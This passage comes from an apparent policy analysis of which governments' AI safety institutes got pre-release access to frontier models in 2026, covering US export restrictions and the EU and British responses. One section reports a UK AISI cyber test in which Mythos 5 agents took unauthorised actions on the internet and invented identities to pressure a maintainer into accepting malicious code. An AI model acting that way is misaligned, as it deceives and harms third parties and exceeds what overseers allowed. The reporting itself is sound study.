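The European Union's difficulties are better documented, because they involved a famous model and officials complained in public. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it first gave access to 12 American technology companies and about 40 other organisations. Politico then asked eight European national cybersecurity agencies what they knew about the model. Only Germany's BSI confirmed that it was talking to Anthropic, according to a summary in The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*. The talks had given the BSI some insight into how the model worked, but no chance to test it. The BSI's head, Claudia Plattner, said it was an urgent question whether tools this powerful would eventually go on general sale.

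Without access to Mythos, the Dutch agency had to rely largely on Anthropic's word that the model could find security flaws better than most people. The agency's spokesperson told Politico that the impact of the vulnerabilities Mythos had found was "difficult to verify without technical details", as quoted in Gizmodo's *European Cyber Agencies Feel Left Out of Anthropic’s Spooky AI Party*. Gizmodo also understood Politico's report to mean that some of the eight agencies had received a limited preview of some kind.

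None of these eight agencies belongs to the network. They protect computer systems, and most of them lacked defender access, or at least enough information to check Anthropic's account. The European Commission's AI Office is the fairer comparison with AISI. In April the office would not say whether it had access to Mythos Preview. LaCasse reports in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* that its director, Lucilla Sioli, told a committee of the European Parliament on 6 May that the office had held discussions with Anthropic, but they had not led to access.

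Sioli also told the committee that "our analysis of the model" had shown significant capabilities. Since the AI Office did not have the model, this analysis must have relied on what others had published or told the office. AISI's evaluation, which had been public for three weeks, was the obvious source.

The Commission wanted access to Mythos, and its digital spokesman, Thomas Regnier, promised that it would obtain the model "if needed" once the AI Office's enforcement powers began in August. Around the same time, Anthropic declined an invitation to discuss the model's cyber risks with members of the European Parliament and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice.

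OpenAI took the opportunity to present itself as more forthcoming. In May George Osborne, a former British finance minister who led the talks for the company, wrote to the Commission offering access to a new model that could find and exploit software flaws. LaCasse's article describes only an offer and talks, although its headline has OpenAI granting access. Osborne said the aim was to ensure Europe's institutions, utilities and important infrastructure were "properly defended". He was therefore offering defender access, and nothing he said suggests the AI Office would get an unreleased model to evaluate.

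### ENISA's tests in September

The EU got hands-on access to a Mythos model five months after AISI published its results. On 10 September Regnier confirmed that ENISA had received Mythos 5, the successor to the preview, and was testing it, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) noted that selected partners had already had the model for three months. The Next Web reported that Anthropic had released a newer version, Mythos 5.1, to approved partners on 1 September, and that ENISA did not have it.

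ENISA's access before September is less clear. Constantin's article in June listed ENISA among those that lost access because of the American export order. The September reports treat Mythos 5 as new to ENISA, and Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI* (2026) adds that Anthropic had promised the access three months earlier. Both accounts could be right if the order came after Anthropic promised access but before ENISA could use the model.

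It is also somewhat unclear whether ENISA has access to Mythos to evaluate it or to use it. *EU Gets Access to Anthropic Cyber AI* (Abdullahi, 2026) presents the access as a chance for European officials to examine the model themselves instead of relying on the developer's assessment. But Nieuws.nl describes a test of how well the model detects vulnerabilities, and its headline says that ENISA may "use" Mythos. Both are natural tasks for a cybersecurity agency, but neither covers the wider risks that the AI Office has to judge.

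Regnier mentioned in passing that ENISA had already received OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra. AISI had tested Astra before its public release, which came only a week before Regnier's remark, so ENISA must have received the model either before the release or within days of it. This may be the most important European case, because if ENISA received Astra before the release, the claim that only the American and British institutes had early access needs an exception. But Regnier did not say when ENISA received the model or what it was doing with it.

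| European body | What it had in 2026 | Timing | Kind of access |
|---|---|---|---|
| BSI, April (The Decoder) | Talks with Anthropic about Mythos Preview | During the limited preview | Briefing only |
| AI Office, to early May (LaCasse) | Talks with Anthropic, no model | During the limited preview | None |
| Commission, May (LaCasse) | An offer of OpenAI's new cyber model | During a limited release | Defender access, offered |
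| ENISA, by 10 September (The New Indian Express) | GPT-6 Astra and other OpenAI models | For Astra, shortly before or after launch | Purpose not stated |
| ENISA, 10 September (Abdullahi) | Mythos 5 | Three months after selected partners | Hands-on testing, mainly of cyber abilities |

### No access, no request or no staff

An institute may have no early results because a developer refused it access, because it never asked, or because it had nobody to run the tests. The best evidence of a developer withholding access comes from the EU. The Commission asked for access to Mythos, talked to Anthropic for months and did not get it until September. But all the reported requests came after Anthropic announced the preview on 7 April, by which time AISI had probably been testing the model for a while. There are no reports of the AI Office asking Anthropic for a model before it was announced.

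Kim's remarks show that South Korea's institute wanted early access and that companies were not offering it. Kim did not name a company that had refused a specific request, and Money Today's point about the missing channel suggests that the government had not set up a regular way to make such requests. Japan seems more likely not to have asked for access, since in March 2026 its institute was still planning the facilities it would need and considering how to work with companies.

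Shortage of staff is the easiest of the three to document. The Japanese institute complains that AI specialists are scarce and that civil service rules limit what it can pay them. The AI Office had serious trouble hiring in autumn 2025, according to The Decoder, and some of its own officials thought it understaffed when the Mythos news broke. The South Korean parliamentarian's office collected figures for four countries, which 김 published in September 2026:

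| Country | Staff | Planned staff | Budget (billion won) |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 7 in the evaluation office, 6 of them technical | Not given | 8.9 |
| Japan | 31 | 60 in 2026, later about 200 | More than 80 |
| United States | 34 | 80 | 23.2 |
| United Kingdom | About 200 | Not given | 121.6 |

These numbers are rough. The South Korean row counts only the evaluation office, and the Japanese institute's March report puts the American staff at about 60. Still, a team of six would struggle to use early access well. AISI had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. In that time, six people could cover only a few of the risks the Korean institute lists, even if they did nothing else.

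The Korean institute is also short of computing power. It has five servers with graphics processors, the chips that run large models, and rents two of those servers from a commercial cloud. The parliamentarian's office warned that this was too little to test the largest models thoroughly. But the shortage matters most for models with public weights, which an institute has to run itself. OpenAI or Anthropic would normally run an unreleased model on its own servers and let the testers connect to it.

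However, a lack of staff cannot explain the whole difference. On these figures, CAISI had only three more people than the Japanese institute and less than a third of the Japanese institute's budget once Japan had added extra money, yet it had tested unreleased models. CAISI could draw on specialists from other American agencies, whom the figure of 34 presumably leaves out, but Japan could in principle do the same, since 12 ministries and agencies take part in its institute.

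## The American restrictions on foreign access in 2026

Until June 2026, the developers largely chose which governments could test their new models. Over the next four months, the American government twice obstructed foreign access, first with a legal order and then with an informal request, and both times it backed down. Published documents and company statements cover the first episode well. Public information about the second, which concerned AISI directly, comes mostly from officials who spoke to newspapers anonymously.

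### The executive order of 2 June

President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026) on 2 June. It defines a "covered frontier model" as one whose ability to carry out cyberattacks passes a threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, based on classified tests.

Trump gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework for such models. Participating developers could give the federal government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", whom they could choose together with officials. Those partners may get the model months before the public does, so RUSI called the arrangement a "preview before the preview". According to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026),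 the White House had reportedly planned on 90 days and shortened the period after lobbying.

The order does not mention AISI or any other foreign institute. It describes the trusted partners as organisations whose early access would help secure critical infrastructure, which suggests the term means defenders rather than evaluators. A developer could keep giving AISI models at any time unless AISI counted as a partner, in which case it would have to wait until the Americans had finished. The September dispute was about whether AISI counted as one.

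Trump also ruled out using this part of the order to require a licence or approval for new models. He put the Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA in charge of the framework. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, had only a consulting role, so the American body that knew AISI best did not lead the work.

### The directive of 12 June

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of defenders. The two are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 passes questions on some dangerous topics to a weaker model, while Mythos 5 has some safeguards lifted.

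Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to both models. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including the company's foreign employees. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it shut both models down for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

The directive is well documented. Anthropic described it the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), and RUSI quotes Lutnick's letter. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, reports that an American official confirmed the order. The firm knew of no earlier case in which the United States had used export controls against a particular frontier model.

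The government's reasons are less clear, because most of what is public comes from Anthropic. The company wrote that the letter gave no details and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. It understood that they were worried about a jailbreak of Fable 5, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws in it. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the model found a few minor flaws that were already known. The company said other public models could find them without a jailbreak.

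Downing Street spent the following weekend asking the White House to exempt Britain. The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* reports that one unnamed source close to Trump told the Telegraph there was "zero chance" of this. But an exemption seems to have been legally possible, since the University of Surrey describes the directive as requiring Anthropic to obtain licences before releasing the models to foreigners. The Commerce Department could presumably have licensed AISI and nobody else. Export specialists doubted that the department had the power to impose the restriction, because foreign customers use a model remotely and nobody ships it abroad.

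Insiders quoted in the same article correctly expected Trump to lift the ban for everyone rather than make an exception for one country. On 26 June Anthropic announced that it could supply Mythos 5 again, but only to selected American organisations, according to Chatham House. South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026) reported that the permission was for "trusted" American firms. Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 was back on sale worldwide the next day.

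Mythos 5 took longer to reach foreigners. Anthropic had offered the EU access to Mythos in early June, after weeks of negotiation, but the directive blocked that access within days. After the controls ended, the company was still "coordinating" with the US government about international partners. ENISA did not start testing Mythos 5 until September.

### Whether AISI lost access in June

AISI very probably lost access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for about 18 days, although neither it nor Anthropic appears to have said so publicly. Its British staff are foreign nationals, and Anthropic wrote that it was removing access "for all users". Chatham House mentions AI safety institutes outside the United States among those affected by the clampdown, but does not name AISI. The failed request for a British exemption also makes it unlikely that Washington had quietly exempted the institute.

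The loss of access had little effect on AISI because it had already done its pre-release work on Fable 5, and the directive could interrupt only later work. Anthropic's statement lists AISI among the organisations that tried to break the model's safeguards in the weeks before launch. Together they spent thousands of hours on this, and none found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities. The directive did not cover Anthropic's other models, and Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, released later that summer, includes results from AISI's tests on simulated computer networks.

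AISI also regained access to Mythos 5 quickly, in a form unavailable to ordinary customers. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that by late July AISI had run the model 43 times on one hacking challenge with the developer's cyber filters switched off.

### Government influence over partner lists

While it eased the directive, the government also became involved in other releases. On 25 June, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to partners the government approved. One was the Office of the National Cyber Director, which later made the September request about AISI. Axios relied on a single unnamed source, but OpenAI did restrict the first release to what it called "a small group of trusted partners".

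OpenAI's executives told reporters that the voluntary framework promised in Trump's order did not exist yet, according to the University of Georgia's *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*. The company was therefore following a procedure with no written rules. Officials finished the framework in August, but the White House did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

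In July CNBC went further and reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the administration was dictating who could use the newest models. A White House official denied that the government approves companies' releases, according to ChinaTechNews' repost of the story, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, describes the lists for Anthropic's Glasswing programme and OpenAI's equivalent, Daybreak, as needing government approval.

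Both accounts may be partly true. Under the June order, officials and developers were supposed to work together voluntarily to choose partners. But Anthropic had just been forced to withdraw its best model overnight, and a company in that position might treat an official's suggestion as an instruction. These lists were for defenders, however, and the reports contain no claim that the government was choosing the developers' evaluators in July.

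### Mythos 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without first giving it to AISI. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Financial Times was first to publish the story and that AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, later acknowledged the lack of access. The Financial Times also reported that comparable American organisations did get the model. Anthropic's system card mentions testing by an outside partner, so at least one external evaluator had access.

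Anthropic did not explain the decision. In its launch announcement, the company said the model was available only to "a set of U.S. organizations" and that it was "coordinating with the U.S. government" to add domestic and international partners. This suggests that the government was involved, though the announcement concerned who could use the model rather than who could evaluate it.

Another possible explanation is a security incident at AISI. On 28 July its security team noticed data leaving one of its test systems through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. AISI then reviewed 122 runs of the challenge by several models and found that in ten of them an agent had taken unauthorised action against real people or organisations on the internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and in one run it invented identities to pressure a volunteer software maintainer to accept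 malicious code. The maintainer did not accept it, and AISI found no evidence of real harm. AISI had deliberately left internet access on and admitted that its set-up had partly enabled the behaviour.

Anthropic paused some outside cyber evaluations after the incident, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. It therefore had its own reason to withhold the next Mythos model from AISI for a while. But a pause in cyber tests would not explain why AISI could not examine the model's safeguards or its knowledge of biology. OpenAI also kept working with AISI, even though its GPT-5.6 Sol had taken the other two unauthorised actions. The government's wishes are therefore more likely to be the main cause, though the incident may have made Anthropic more willing to follow them.

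OpenAI let AISI test GPT-6 Astra before its public release, days after Anthropic had withheld Mythos 5.1. When journalists asked about Anthropic, Britain's Cabinet Office pointed to this test and did not criticise the company.

### Exception, precedent or start of a trend

In mid-September, The Next Web collected analysts' conflicting views on what the Mythos 5.1 decision meant. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change, a London policy organisation, thought the decision was "just the start of what is to come". He argued that Washington increasingly sees its lead in AI as a security asset. Seen that way, a British-led network of institutes that depend on early access to American models could look like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. McBride called any British AI strategy that relied on AISI beyond the next two years "unserious".

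Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, saw a "worrying precedent". He was more concerned about safety than about Britain's position. AISI has more capacity than CAISI, so a model may be tested less thoroughly if only the Americans test it. That would affect American users as much as British ones, whether or not McBride is right about Washington's motives.

On the most optimistic view, Mythos 5.1 was a single exception and not evidence of a policy, given that AISI had tested the Mythos preview in the spring and had just tested Astra. The Next Web proposed checking whether Anthropic's next frontier model reached AISI before release.

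Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September. According to Kelly, it had not submitted the model to AISI. Opus 5.5 belongs to a less capable line than Mythos, so it was arguably not the right model for checking whether Mythos 5.1 was an isolated case. But two days later, a newspaper report made it hard to keep treating Mythos 5.1 as an exception.

### The September request

On 24 September Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until the American government had tested them. Politico cited a person familiar with the matter and a senior administration official, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day.

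These sources were all anonymous, and neither government published the request. The evidence is still good, because at least two of the sources were officials, from opposite sides of the dispute, and the British government would have known if models had stopped arriving. The companies' response is less certain. Politico's impression was that Anthropic had complied so far, but it is unclear whether OpenAI withheld GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which it also launched on 22 September.

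The senior official explained the request to Politico by saying, "Because they're American companies." The aim was to make sure American systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners.

This explanation makes some sense as a reason for delaying defenders' access abroad. If a model can find flaws in widely used software, American hospitals and banks are safer when they can repair their systems before many other people have the model. It is a weaker reason for keeping a model from AISI, where a small number of government staff would use it for tests. The official might have cited the risk of a leak, or the July incident in which a British test had reached real systems, but the reported explanation mentions neither.

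### Was it policy for every new model?

The official also told Politico that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". The releases after the June order do not show a consistent ban on British testing:

| Model | Release in 2026 | Did AISI test it before release? | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June | Yes | Anthropic's statement |
| GPT-5.6 | From late June | Unclear, but AISI was using GPT-5.6 Sol by late July | Bot Mutiny |
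| Claude Opus 5 | Summer | Probably, since AISI's results are in the system card | Anthropic |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 1 September | No | AISI's director, in Stan |
| GPT-6 Astra | Early September | Yes | Cabinet Office, in The Next Web |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September | No | Kelly |
| GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | 22 September | Unclear | Kelly |

Astra is the hardest case for the official to explain, because OpenAI released it only about three weeks before Politico's report. If the policy barred AISI from having a model before release, either OpenAI broke it or the government did not apply it to the company's flagship.

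The official may have meant only that the Americans go first. If so, American testers could have finished with Astra early enough to give AISI some time with it before the launch. Fable 5 is also consistent with this reading, since Anthropic lists the American government among its pre-release testers. Nobody has published dates showing who started first.

But a rule about the order of testing does not easily explain why the request covered Opus 5.5. Anthropic had already launched the model when Politico's report appeared, so keeping it from AISI would no longer have kept it from the public. The request could still have denied AISI special access, such as to a version without safeguards, but it would have done little to give American defenders a head start.

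Officials may have settled on the policy only over the summer and applied it unevenly at first. Anthropic was in a poor position to resist, because the Pentagon had labelled it a "supply chain risk" earlier in the year and the two were still in court over the label in July. This explanation is a guess, and nobody outside the government can check whether the testing framework contains a rule about foreign testers while the framework remains secret.

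### The reversal in October

The reversal, too, first became public through one newspaper, The Telegraph, which reported on 11 October that the administration had dropped its objection. Reuters relayed the story without confirming it, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Trump's representatives did not immediately respond to the agency's questions, according to The Straits Times.

*UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) gives more of the Telegraph's account, reporting that the change followed private lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, and restored AISI's access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Politico had named only Anthropic and OpenAI. Either the September request was broader than Politico knew, or the Telegraph listed the developers that AISI usually works with. If the request did cover Google DeepMind, American officials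 were restricting the British government's access to unreleased models from a company headquartered in London.

The interruption probably lasted longer than the 17 days usually cited. That is the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports that made the two decisions public, not between the dates the decisions took effect. AISI had already missed Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, 40 days before the Telegraph's story.

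British lobbying seems to have worked better in October than in June. In June the government wanted an exception to a formal order covering all foreigners and got nothing until Washington lifted the order for everyone. The September request was informal and concerned only Britain, so officials could drop it without changing the rules for any other country. Reuters interpreted the change as a softer American attitude to international work on AI safety. Butcher was less hopeful, since Prime Minister Andy Burnham wanted common international safety standards while Trump thought developers should largely police themselves.

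The reversal meant that developers could again give AISI their models without displeasing the White House, but it did not oblige them to do so. Some British campaigners had called for mandatory testing even before the September request. In November, Cavanaugh and Camilleri concluded that AISI could no longer take its privileged access for granted.

### The November releases

The first major releases after the reversal came in November, when Anthropic launched Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on the 9th and OpenAI followed with GPT-6.2 Astra. Access to the Mythos line had become easier for defenders. Anthropic had launched Mythos 5.1 only for a set of American organisations, but it invited organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research to apply for Mythos 5.2 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

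It is unclear whether AISI tested Mythos 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra before release. According to *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz's (2026) review of the system card, METR reported on Mythos 5.2's capabilities, so at least one outside evaluator examined that model. But METR is American, and according to the Financial Times, American organisations had also received Mythos 5.1 when AISI did not.

Anthropic and AISI were clearly cooperating again by 23 October, when they published parallel reports on the July incident. Anthropic noted in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) that AISI no longer enables internet access as standard in its cyber tests, which removed one reason Anthropic might have had for holding back a model. However, the reports concerned Mythos 5, which had been out since June, and cooperation on an old model does not prove that AISI received a new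 one. Eight days after the Mythos 5.2 launch, Cavanaugh and Camilleri described access as restored, citing the Telegraph's October story. GPT-6 Astra, in early September, therefore remains the latest clear case of AISI testing a leading American model before its release.

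## Does hosting the developers explain who gets access?

The second premise gives two reasons for the American and British institutes' early access, that developers are based in their countries and that their governments carry political weight. The first reason, which Thurnherr described as a shared jurisdiction, fits the American institute well, but it applies to AISI only because Google DeepMind has its head office in London. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) did not count that office as hosting. Their *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* covers the rules of twenty jurisdictions without a frontier developer, including Britain.

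A country counted as hosting a frontier developer if a company headquartered there had trained a model using more than 10^26 calculations, a threshold taken from a Californian law. France and Canada were borderline cases because their developers, Mistral and Cohere, use less computing power than that.

Political weight does little to explain why Britain has had early access and France, as far as anyone has reported, has not. To check that their sample was varied, Schwab and colleagues scored each jurisdiction on its economy, defence, resources, diplomacy, institutions and role in international AI governance. No jurisdiction scored higher than France, at 8.15. However, the scores do not specifically measure influence over American companies, which is the kind of political weight that could explain access.

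### Four sources of leverage

A host country's leverage could come from legal authority over the company, government contracts, classified knowledge the government offers in exchange for access, or physical proximity and personal ties.

The June 2026 directive against Anthropic is the clearest use of legal authority. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes it as an "is-informed letter", which tells one company that it needs a licence for particular exports. The Commerce Department cited a 2018 law on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a rule against exports that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

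Both grounds were doubtful. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the department had advised companies that using software remotely, without receiving the underlying technology, does not count as an export. Congress was considering a bill to let the department regulate remote access, which suggests that the department did not already have this power. One of Anthropic's customers, a company with employees in Canada, went to court to overturn the directive. But Anthropic shut the models down without waiting for a ruling, so the directive took effect even though it might not have survived a legal challenge.

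The way developers supply their models also helps the host government. Customers use a closed model on servers that the developer controls, so the developer can cut them off at any time. According to Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence*, this makes restrictions on such models enforceable, unlike restrictions on goods that have already left the country. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department kept its power to withdraw access after it lifted the June controls.

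Government contracts are a subtler form of pressure. Companies that hope to win them have a reason to cooperate, and RUSI adds that a company labelled a supply-chain risk is in a weak position to refuse. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon only partly supports this. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) says the label had "effectively blacklisted" the company, but its testing agreement with CAISI was still in force two months later. Anthropic may not have needed contracts as a reason to cooperate, or it may have hoped to win them back. By then, the White House was drafting guidance that would let agencies use Anthropic's new models despite the label.

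A government can also offer knowledge that the companies lack. Marta Granados Hernández, a policy fellow at the think tank CEPA, writes in CEPA's article on AISI that government institutes have national security information that developers do not. A company may be unable to tell whether its model's answer about a nuclear weapon is accurate, but some governments can. A government does not need to host the company to have this advantage. Britain can offer this knowledge to OpenAI in California, and France, which also has nuclear weapons, presumably could too.

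Being close to the developers explains less about access than one might expect. According to TIME, the American institute had its offices in Maryland and Colorado in January 2025, far from OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco. AISI built its personal ties to the companies largely by hiring their researchers, including well-known people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. AISI's location should have helped it most with Google DeepMind. The company kept its promise in early 2024, but it released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without giving AISI access beforehand. Sixty British parliamentarians complained about this in an open letter.

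### Obtaining access and blocking it

The host country was surprisingly slow to obtain access. The American institute signed its first agreements 15 months after the Downing Street meeting, and its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI only after three years. Microsoft and xAI are clearly American companies, so hosting them did not automatically give the American government early access to their models.

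The government's interest in testing had to change first. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) describes the May agreements as a sharp change from the administration's earlier emphasis on fast innovation without guardrails. They came a day after reports that the White House was considering formal reviews of new models. Officials had told executives from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI about the early plans the week before.

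This timing is the best evidence that hosting helps a government obtain access. A company that expects compulsory tests has a reason to volunteer for milder ones, and only a government with authority over the company can credibly threaten to require them. The evidence is still circumstantial, because the parties may have been negotiating the agreements for months. The same uncertainty applies to GPT-5.6, which OpenAI first released only to a small group at the government's request. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff that this was "not our preferred long term model", according to a memo quoted by Axios. But OpenAI had been working with officials on the release since before the June directive, so fear of a similar order cannot have started the cooperation.

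The June directive and the September request are much better evidence of a host country's power to block access. No other government is known to have stopped a developer from giving a foreign institute access, and Britain has not tried to stop Google DeepMind from doing so.

Blocking access is also easier for the host government than compelling it, because the government only needs to persuade the company to do nothing. To test a model well, an institute needs the developer's staff to set up accounts, remove safeguards and answer questions for days or weeks. The AI Security Institute credits Anthropic and OpenAI with supplying unreleased tools and details of their safeguards for some of its tests. A reluctant company could provide this help slowly or badly, even under orders.

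Outsiders may not notice when a government blocks access. On 9 September, Ruberry (2026) wrote in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to AISI. Politico reported the White House's request 15 days later. A government could therefore also have been behind earlier refusals that looked like company decisions, though there is no evidence of this for Claude 3 or Gemini 2.5 Pro.

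American leverage also affects governments that host no frontier developers. At the G7 summit in June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick proposed giving "trusted partners" privileged access to the newest models. In a separate article on the export controls, Granados Hernández warned that Washington could then grant or remove access as it liked. Britain could be named a trusted partner and lose that status a month later.

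None of this explains how AISI first obtained its access. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* reports that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament on 8 July 2026 that AISI was receiving recent core models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before release. Britain had no host country's authority over Anthropic or OpenAI, and TIME describes Britain's jurisdiction over the most powerful AI companies as minimal.

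### Skill, staff and an early start

The simplest rival explanation is that UK AISI gets access because it is good at testing. It has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, and it lists priority access to a public computing programme worth over £1.5 billion. Companies get useful work in return for access, as OpenAI did with GPT-5, and a company that wants its safeguards tested would rather give its model to a team that can break them.

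But skill cannot explain the original promise. In May 2023 the British task force was a month old and had no record of testing anything. The American institute did not have a large team when it signed its agreements. Araujo and colleagues put it at around a dozen staff and $10 million in October 2024, two months after it signed. Canada had set aside C$50 million for its institute and the EU's AI Office started with €46.5 million, so neither was obviously poorer than the American institute.

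Skill also comes partly from access. People who want to study unreleased models have a reason to work at an institute that receives them, and its staff improve with practice. If Japan's institute had received Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, it might have had a stronger team by 2026. AISI's skill is therefore a better explanation of why companies kept cooperating, and gave it deeper access, than of why they started.

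Britain's early start is a better explanation for its access than hosting developers. Companies had reason to be generous to the first government that asked, because no others were asking, and stricter with later ones, because each additional institute adds work and increases the risk of leaks.

But Japan also started early. It founded its institute in February 2024, six months before the American institute signed its first agreements, yet two years later it was still planning the facilities it would need for independent tests. The EU's AI Office also dates from early 2024. *Looking Ahead* (Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reports that by March 2025 the office had carried out no technical evaluations and was still looking for a lead scientific adviser. An early start seems to help only if the institute soon uses it to build testing capacity.

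### A prime minister's request and an intelligence alliance

Rishi Sunak's meeting with the three chief executives is the one event that clearly led to a promise of access. TIME's account suggests Sunak's personal interest mattered. After a polite conversation about economic opportunities, he surprised the visitors by asking why they had signed a statement comparing AI to pandemics and nuclear war. A company would find it awkward to refuse early tests just after its chief executive had called its product a danger to the world.

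The weakness of this explanation is that most of the companies reportedly did not keep the promise at first. Anthropic began cooperating only shortly before Sunak left office and continued under later prime ministers. So the request to the chief executives created the opportunity for access, but the day-to-day work of officials and testers probably mattered more afterwards.

Other leaders have met the same people. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, met bilaterally with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, at the G7 summit in June 2026, but no early access for the French institute was reported afterwards. This is a weak counterexample, because it is not known whether Macron asked for access, and because Anthropic had far more to lose from annoying the US government by 2026 than it did in 2023.

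Britain's security alliance with the United States is another possible explanation for its institute's access. Herbie Bradley, who helped set up AISI, told CEPA that the partnership between the two governments was "very robust" and attributed this to Five Eyes, the intelligence-sharing arrangement between the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The alliance makes it easier for the two institutes to discuss sensitive findings, and their 2024 agreement provided for staff exchanges.

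However, Canada and Australia belong to both Five Eyes and the network, and neither is known to have tested an unreleased frontier model. The alliance did not protect Britain in 2026 either. The June directive made no exception for allies, and the September request singled out AISI. A more modest version of the argument fits better. The companies granted AISI access for their own reasons, and the US government could have objected at any time but saw no need to object to a close ally until 2026.

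### Europe's rules and its exclusion from Mythos

RUSI's remark about developers' wariness of the EU's AI Office suggests a different explanation, that developers are reluctant to give access to a body that can penalise them. If AISI finds that a model is dangerous, it can tell the company, ministers and the public. The AI Office can use the same finding in an investigation that ends in a fine, so a company that gives the office an unreleased model may be supplying evidence against itself.

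In an article for CEPA, Ieva Ilves, an adviser to Ukraine's digital ministry, argued that Anthropic's exclusion of Europe from Mythos was rational. Under the EU's AI Act, a developer's obligations begin when it places a model on the European market. A model that can hack on its own would probably count as a systemic risk, so Anthropic would have to document it, test it against attacks and cooperate with the AI Office. Breaking the rules could cost Anthropic up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Anthropic might avoid these obligations by keeping Mythos in a closed preview.

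Ilves gave two other reasons besides fines. Europe lacked a secure laboratory that companies and intelligence agencies trusted, and Washington no longer fully trusted its European allies. These reasons reinforced each other. Companies could cite European law to justify restricting access, Washington could cite national security, and Europe went without access either way. Ilves wanted Europe to keep its regulation, build a secure testing facility, and create a confidential procedure for evaluating sensitive models under the AI Act.

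Later events count against the legal part of this argument. In June Anthropic put Fable 5, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5, on general sale. If the company had been trying to keep its most capable technology out of the Act's reach, it stopped after two months. ENISA began testing Mythos 5 in September, a month after the AI Office's enforcement powers took effect. By Ilves's reasoning, those powers should have made Anthropic more cautious. The Next Web concluded that Anthropic had not shut Europe out entirely.

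OpenAI was subject to the same rules, but it offered the Commission a cyber model in May and had supplied ENISA with GPT-6 Astra by September. The AI Act also cannot explain why Anthropic left out Japan, South Korea and Canada, which are not subject to it. In April almost every government was left out, as Europe was.

RUSI's narrower point still holds despite these objections. ENISA advises on cybersecurity and does not enforce the AI Act against model developers, so a company could give ENISA a model that it would hesitate to give the AI Office. Ilves's point about the missing laboratory also remains plausible, given how little testing the AI Office had done by March 2025. But Ilves cites no statement from Anthropic about its reasons, and Washington's directive delayed European access in June regardless of what Anthropic wanted.

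### Seven governments compared

The table applies each explanation to seven governments. "Yes" means the government has the feature that is supposed to lead to early access. The row on testing teams uses figures available for 2024 to 2026, and the last row counts only known tests or agreements.

| | United States | United Kingdom | EU | France | Canada | Japan | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
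| Hosts a frontier developer | Yes | Partly | No | No | No | No | No |
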